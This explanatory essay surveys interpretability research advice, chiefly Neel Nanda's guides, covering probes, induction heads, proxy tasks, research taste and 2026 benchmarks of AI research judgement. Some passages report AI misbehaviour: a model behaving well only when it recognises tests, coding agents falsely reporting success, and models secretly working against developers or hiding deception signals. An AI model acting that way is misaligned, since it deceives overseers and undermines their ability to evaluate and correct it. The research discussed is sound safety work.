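|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | white | −1 | 1 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 |
| White | white | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, am + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give a + b + c and −a − b + c. Both should be positive, so their total, 2c, must be positive too. The two white cases also add up to 2c, but their total must be negative, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which gives 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. A linear probe for "mine" only has to read off m.

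"Mine" and "theirs" also suit the task better because the model plays both sides of a symmetrical game, where the same rules apply whoever is moving. A person would probably track black and white discs by updating the board after each move. Nanda points out that a transformer can't keep a running record like this and has to compute the whole board in parallel.

The case also shows why a probe has to be simple. The nonlinear probes found real information, but they did part of the calculation themselves, which hid how the model represented that information. Nanda's extreme example is a probe as powerful as GPT-3 attached to a very poor language model. The probe could pick out adjectives whether or not the language model represented them.

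Even a simple probe shows only a correlation, as in the "social security" example. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its "mine" directions, a researcher would have to change an activation along one of them and check whether the predicted moves change to match the altered board.

### Four principles

When Trazzi asked Nanda about the right mindset, he gave four principles. The first was ambition, meaning the belief that a model's algorithms are there to be understood. He has since become less ambitious. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their DeepMind team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards directly solving problems that matter for safety. Nanda had come to think that models combine some understandable structure with a very long tail of minor rules of thumb, which would make a complete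 explanation practically impossible.

He also favours depth over breadth. People often ask how he knows that an algorithm found in one model will turn up in another, and he says he doesn't. He wants to know what a particular model has learned, even if others differ. He still advises reading broadly in the first month to get to know the field.

The third principle is scepticism. Nanda's main example of people not being sceptical enough is that they leave out baselines. They decide a number is big without checking what they would have got by shuffling the data or guessing at random.

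Finally, researchers need an intuition for how models work, so that they can sketch on paper the algorithms a transformer might learn and recognise when an experiment makes no sense. In a GPT-style model, for instance, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a claim that the model's processing of the third word depends on the fifth must be wrong. Nanda recommends the ARENA exercises for developing this intuition.

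### Signs of trouble and when to stop

In the 2022 guide, Nanda says that the most common mistake among junior researchers is to invent an elaborate explanation and miss a simple one. For example, a beginner might find that switching off the first layer's neurons ruins the answer to a particular prompt, and conclude that those neurons contain the relevant fact. But the neurons may be extremely important for every prompt, which the beginner could check by running the same test on a few unrelated prompts.

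Cherry-picking is harder for readers to spot, because a paper may show only its best examples. Nanda asks researchers to include some randomly selected ones, and to record which predictions they made before seeing the results. He also wants them to read their data, because it is often worse than they think. He is especially suspicious of exciting results, since most true results are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting.

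Projects can also fail simply because they go on too long. The 2025 guide gives these rules for when to stop:

| Situation | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| About to run an experiment that takes more than 30 minutes | Think about whether something else would give the information faster |
| Two hours without learning anything in a short project | Try another approach |
| Two or three approaches have led nowhere in a short project | Feel free to choose another problem |
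| More than five hours without learning anything new in a longer project | Probably try another approach |
| More than two days without learning anything new in a longer project | Seriously consider dropping it |

These limits are rules of thumb, and Nanda gives no data to support them. He also warns against switching so often that one never learns how to get unstuck. He suggests that someone who is stuck but not ready to give up try changing the prompt, reading more examples, using a probe, or spending five minutes listing things to be curious about.

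### Learning and coding with language models

Nanda expected the 2025 guide's section on language models to date quickly. The guide, still dated September 2025, recommends GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. His advice on how to use them has lasted better. He suggests giving the model the paper or the library's source code, explaining the idea to it in one's own words, and asking for corrections and exercises. Because models tend to flatter, he recommends pretending that someone else wrote the explanation and wants brutally honest feedback. He compares answers from several models when a fact matters.

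Nanda thinks people working through ARENA should write the code themselves and use a language model only as a tutor. Once they are doing research, he thinks it is a mistake not to use models heavily. He credits better models with much of the striking improvement he saw in his MATS mentees over six months. In 2025 he preferred Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model, to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs by itself. He thought Claude Code was tempting but bad for learning, and that it made the model's code harder to read.

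That preference now looks dated as advice about research. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* describes a workflow built mostly around Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and reports that it gets more done with less effort. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), says he used to test a new idea by putting something together clumsily or asking a student to run a quick experiment. Now Claude Code gives him a first answer with almost no human effort and a few days of computing time. This should help beginners too, since they have ideas to test but little experience in testing them.

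Agents are less suited to the quick, exploratory style that Nanda teaches. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that researchers usually work in notebooks, where they can load a large model once and keep it in memory while they run small pieces of code. Most agents instead write a complete program and run it from the beginning. If the program spends several minutes loading a model and then hits a trivial error, the agent has to fix the error and reload the model.

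Agents can also report success when they have not done what they were asked. *Agentic Coding Ascension Notes* recommends testing their claims wherever a reasonable test exists, reading the code, and having the agent draw a plot instead of relying on its analysis. In the happiness experiment, a researcher could have the agent turn off random sampling and set α to zero, then check that the output exactly matches the unmodified model's. For results that people intend to publish, Nanda recommends writing the code for a key experiment again by hand if a model wrote most of it.

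## Choosing a problem and developing research taste

Repeating a published experiment teaches a beginner the tools, but a researcher eventually has to decide what to study. This includes choosing between a toy model, which is small enough to analyze completely, and a real language model, which is what people ultimately want to understand.

### Toy models and real ones

Nanda's best example in favour of toy models is the induction head. A transformer's attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and an induction head is one that continues repeated text. Nanda illustrates this with his own name. "Nanda" is normally an unlikely word to follow "Neel", but if "Neel Nanda" has already appeared five times in the text, it is a very good guess. Models can also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which are so unlike their training data that the models can't be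 relying on memorised phrases.

Attention works by matching tokens to each other. Each token has a query, which describes the information to look for, a key, which describes the information on offer, and a value, which is the information itself. A head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies the values of the best matches. The difficulty is that each key initially depends on its own token alone. The key for "Nanda" therefore contains no sign that "Neel" came just before it, and the network needs two layers to get round this. Suppose the text is "Neel Nanda spoke, and then Neel":

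1. In the first layer, a head copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector at "Nanda" now records that the previous token was "Neel".
2. In the second layer, the final "Neel" produces a query for tokens that came after an earlier "Neel". The key at "Nanda" matches.
3. The head copies the value from "Nanda", which raises the score of "Nanda" as the next token.

Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in two-layer transformers that had attention but no neurons. For a sequel they were writing at the same time, they found the heads in models with up to 13 billion weights. Nanda later found them in Chinchilla, a private DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. He considers the discovery one of the best vindications of studying tiny models.

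It convinced people because the researchers then checked large models. Nanda complains that people who come to AI safety through theoretical arguments often build elegant theories on toy models and stop there. Some write detailed research proposals that never include testing the idea on a real language model. He calls this a crucial mistake, because real models are "messy and ugly and cursed".

Nanda has since become stricter about toy models. In their December 2025 post, Nanda, Smith and colleagues leave toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small off their list of good places for open-ended exploration, because they think it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't carry over to the most advanced models. They would still support a toy-model project if it had an especially convincing link to a real problem. The work on induction heads might not have met that standard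 at the start, when nobody knew that large models had them too.

### The 200 open problems and later fads

Newcomers in 2023 could choose a problem from Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which sorted problems into nine categories: toy language models, circuits in real language models, algorithmic tasks, superposition, changes during training, tools and automation, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn. Nanda rated the problems by difficulty and advised people to start with the easiest. In July 2024 he added a note that the list was out of date.

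On The Inside View, Nanda called superposition "probably the big open problem in the field". He wanted to know whether a model a hundred times bigger learns the same algorithms as a small one. He also suggested training a network from several random starts, reverse-engineering every version, and compiling a "periodic table" of the algorithms it could learn.

Nanda now advises against some of this work. In the 2025 guide he warns that the field has fads, which are popular for a year or so, make some progress, run into limitations and fade. Someone catching up on the literature may not notice that researchers have moved on. He names three:

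| Line of work | Why Nanda no longer recommends it |
|---|---|
| Toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own grokking work | Researchers already know that such models are sometimes understandable, and more specific findings are unlikely to carry over to real models |
| Finding which attention heads or layers perform a task | These parts often have no clear meaning of their own, so finding the circuit rarely led to deeper insights |
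| Small improvements to sparse autoencoders, or simple demonstrations of them | They did not transform the field as he had hoped |

The periodic table, at least for toy models, would fall under the first of these. Superposition is still an obstacle, but Nanda has lost confidence in sparse autoencoders as a way to overcome it. He makes an exception for a beginner's first throwaway projects, where novelty doesn't matter, and he still recommends them as a tool within a larger investigation.

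Nanda, Smith and colleagues learned this from their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of their 2024. Sparse autoencoders rebuild an activation from a small number of features and always leave some error. The team tried to reduce that error for a given number of active features. Looking back, they could not say what a lower error meant, or how low it had to be for the method to be useful.

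They learned more from tasks with a clear result. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on a few of these features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as features that track whether a model knows any facts about the person or thing being discussed.

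A case at Anthropic also influenced them. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team there subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

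### The turn away from full explanation

In 2023 Nanda guessed that researchers could in theory answer most reasonable questions about why GPT-4 did what it did. He thought they were limited much more by their own lack of skill than by anything about the models. In the 2025 guide he calls the dream of complete reverse engineering "basically doomed", because models have a long tail of minor rules of thumb.

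Nanda, Smith and colleagues give further reasons. The error in sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the first part was doing. Models also increasingly rely on long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. Introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin says Nanda doubts that anyone can overcome the barriers before competition pushes companies to deploy AI as capable as people.

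The change was partly one of emphasis. Even in 2023, Nanda said that the field might completely fail and that nobody should count on it. He also discussed a linear probe that Collin Burns had developed to detect when a model is lying. Nanda distinguished it from ambitious reverse engineering and said that it needed few resources and was far from foolproof, but that it would be embarrassing not to try it. He now puts much more weight on simple methods like this.

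Some researchers still defend the ambitious aim. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a model secretly working against its developers may behave exactly like one that isn't, so researchers need to see the mechanism to tell them apart. Future systems will also differ from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of whether it will keep working. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random until it runs.

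Gao also thinks progress is measurable. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and check whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, but methods have improved on weaker tests. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

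That is a large improvement, but his team got it by training new models designed to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models. Until someone does that, the result gives little reason to think researchers can fully explain the models people use.

A commenter on Gao's post makes perhaps the best argument for his side. If developers find a sign of deception inside a model and train the model until the sign disappears, they may have taught it to be honest, or only to hide the sign. This limits how far they can rely on any simple detector, whereas a deeper understanding might let them fix the cause. Another commenter replies that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and sees little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to understand models better than simple methods allow.

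The two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans. Nanda, Smith and colleagues call ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and don't want it to stop. They claim only that one more researcher would probably do more good working on something else.

### What Nanda recommends now

Nanda, Smith and colleagues want every project to include a proxy task, which is a task on today's models that has a checkable result and indicates progress towards a more distant goal. For instance, if the goal is to uncover hidden aims in future AI systems, one team can train a model to have a secret aim and see whether another team can discover it. Nanda and his colleagues suggest that researchers ask themselves whether success at the task would convince them that the goal was closer.

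Researchers can start from curiosity rather than a proxy task and find the task later, as Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin did in a MATS project. They compared a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, with the base model it was trained from, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. Large differences were rare and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. When they gave the base model the word "Wait", it continued fairly well.

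They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but timed it badly. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

For less experienced researchers, Nanda and his colleagues often recommend a mixture: choose a provisional proxy task, explore it for a few days, then keep it or change it. The 2025 guide suggests several starting points, including:

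- Test whether published probes for true and false statements work on a newer model, and try to break them.
- Take a model that someone has trained to keep a secret word, and try as many methods as possible to find the word.
- Explore models that became broadly malicious after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the whole approach "quietly broken" and criticises judging interpretability tools by a chosen measure of success. Nanda and his colleagues acknowledge some of this risk. A lie detector could score highly on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", but miss real strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to replace the task when it stops tracking the goal.

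A commenter on the post by Nanda, Smith and colleagues objects that planning for impact leads people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Lindsey also works more freely, and finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced something useful. Nanda and his colleagues admire this work, but point out that Lindsey's team has early access to new models and excellent research taste, which most people starting out lack.

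### What research taste is

Nanda did not discuss research taste by name in the 2023 interview, but he wrote about it at length in 2025. He defines it as the intuition and judgement that guide a researcher's decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. This includes choosing a problem, and also deciding which odd result to investigate, which experiment would settle a question and which finding matters most to readers. He divides it into four parts:

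- Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that a result looks wrong.
- A conceptual framework is the knowledge that lets a researcher explain and check that feeling, such as how transformers work and what each technique can show.
- A sense of the big picture covers which problems matter and what people have already tried.
- Conviction keeps a researcher going through setbacks.

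Nanda compares developing taste to training a neural network, which needs many examples, but finished projects supply very few. Chris Olah estimates in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that people find out only a few times a year whether an idea was good. Because feedback is this slow, Nanda tells beginners to borrow their first ideas.

### Exercises for developing taste

Olah's exercises replace slow feedback with faster, less reliable feedback. In one, a researcher lists ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and then discusses any disagreements. Nanda adds that researchers should write down their own ratings before they see the mentor's. If a researcher rates an idea 9 and the mentor rates it 3, the researcher can learn in ten minutes about a flaw that might have taken months to discover.

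Nanda extends this to ordinary meetings. He suggests writing a list of questions beforehand, predicting the mentor's answers, and asking about any surprising answers. Paraphrasing the mentor's reasoning helps reveal misunderstandings.

People without a mentor can practise on papers. They read the introduction, then predict the methods and main results before reading on. Where the researchers' choices differ from their predictions, they try to work out why. Nanda warns that papers are a biased sample because failed projects are less likely to appear, and that even good papers contain poor decisions. Olah suggests that when someone else publishes an idea they once had, researchers can also compare the result with what they expected.

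There is little evidence that these exercises work, beyond the experience of the people who recommend them. Olah thinks they helped him and a few people he mentored. Copying a mentor also has a drawback if the mentor has poor judgement. Olah quotes the researcher Christian Szegedy, who says that most of his mistakes came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah sees some truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

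### Excitement and conviction

On The Inside View, Nanda says people should give more weight to finding work that excites them. He enjoys interpretability and is good at it, and he thinks this makes him so much more productive that he wouldn't switch to scalable oversight even if it were twice as important. Olah also advises people not to force themselves to work on something that doesn't excite them.

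In the 2025 guide, Nanda warns that novices often become convinced of their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones. This limits the earlier advice without contradicting it. Excitement is a good reason to choose a field, because it affects how hard and how well a person works for years, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular hypothesis is true. Nanda doesn't think overconfidence is a disaster in a short project, and says it can be useful to pursue a thrilling idea once or twice and find out it was wrong. He recommends writing down beforehand why the idea should work, so that the researcher can learn from the failure.

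### Can AI systems supply the judgement?

If AI systems had good research taste, beginners could borrow it from them. Two groups tested this in 2026 and got very different results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments for a problem they are given. It has eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

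They also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits but designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing time to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily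 checked results, and Nanda expects people to learn fastest under the same conditions.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, agreement reached 68% on judgements they were strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human agreement of 77%.

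The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so even this result was hard to tell from chance. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

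*TasteVal* scores answers against the results of real experiments, while *TASTE* scores them against expert opinion about work that nobody has done. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators made a similar distinction between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify research, and doubted that progress on one benchmark for hard-to-verify research would carry over to others. A beginner without a mentor can therefore reasonably ask a current model which experiment to run next, but has much less reason to trust its advice on which project to choose.
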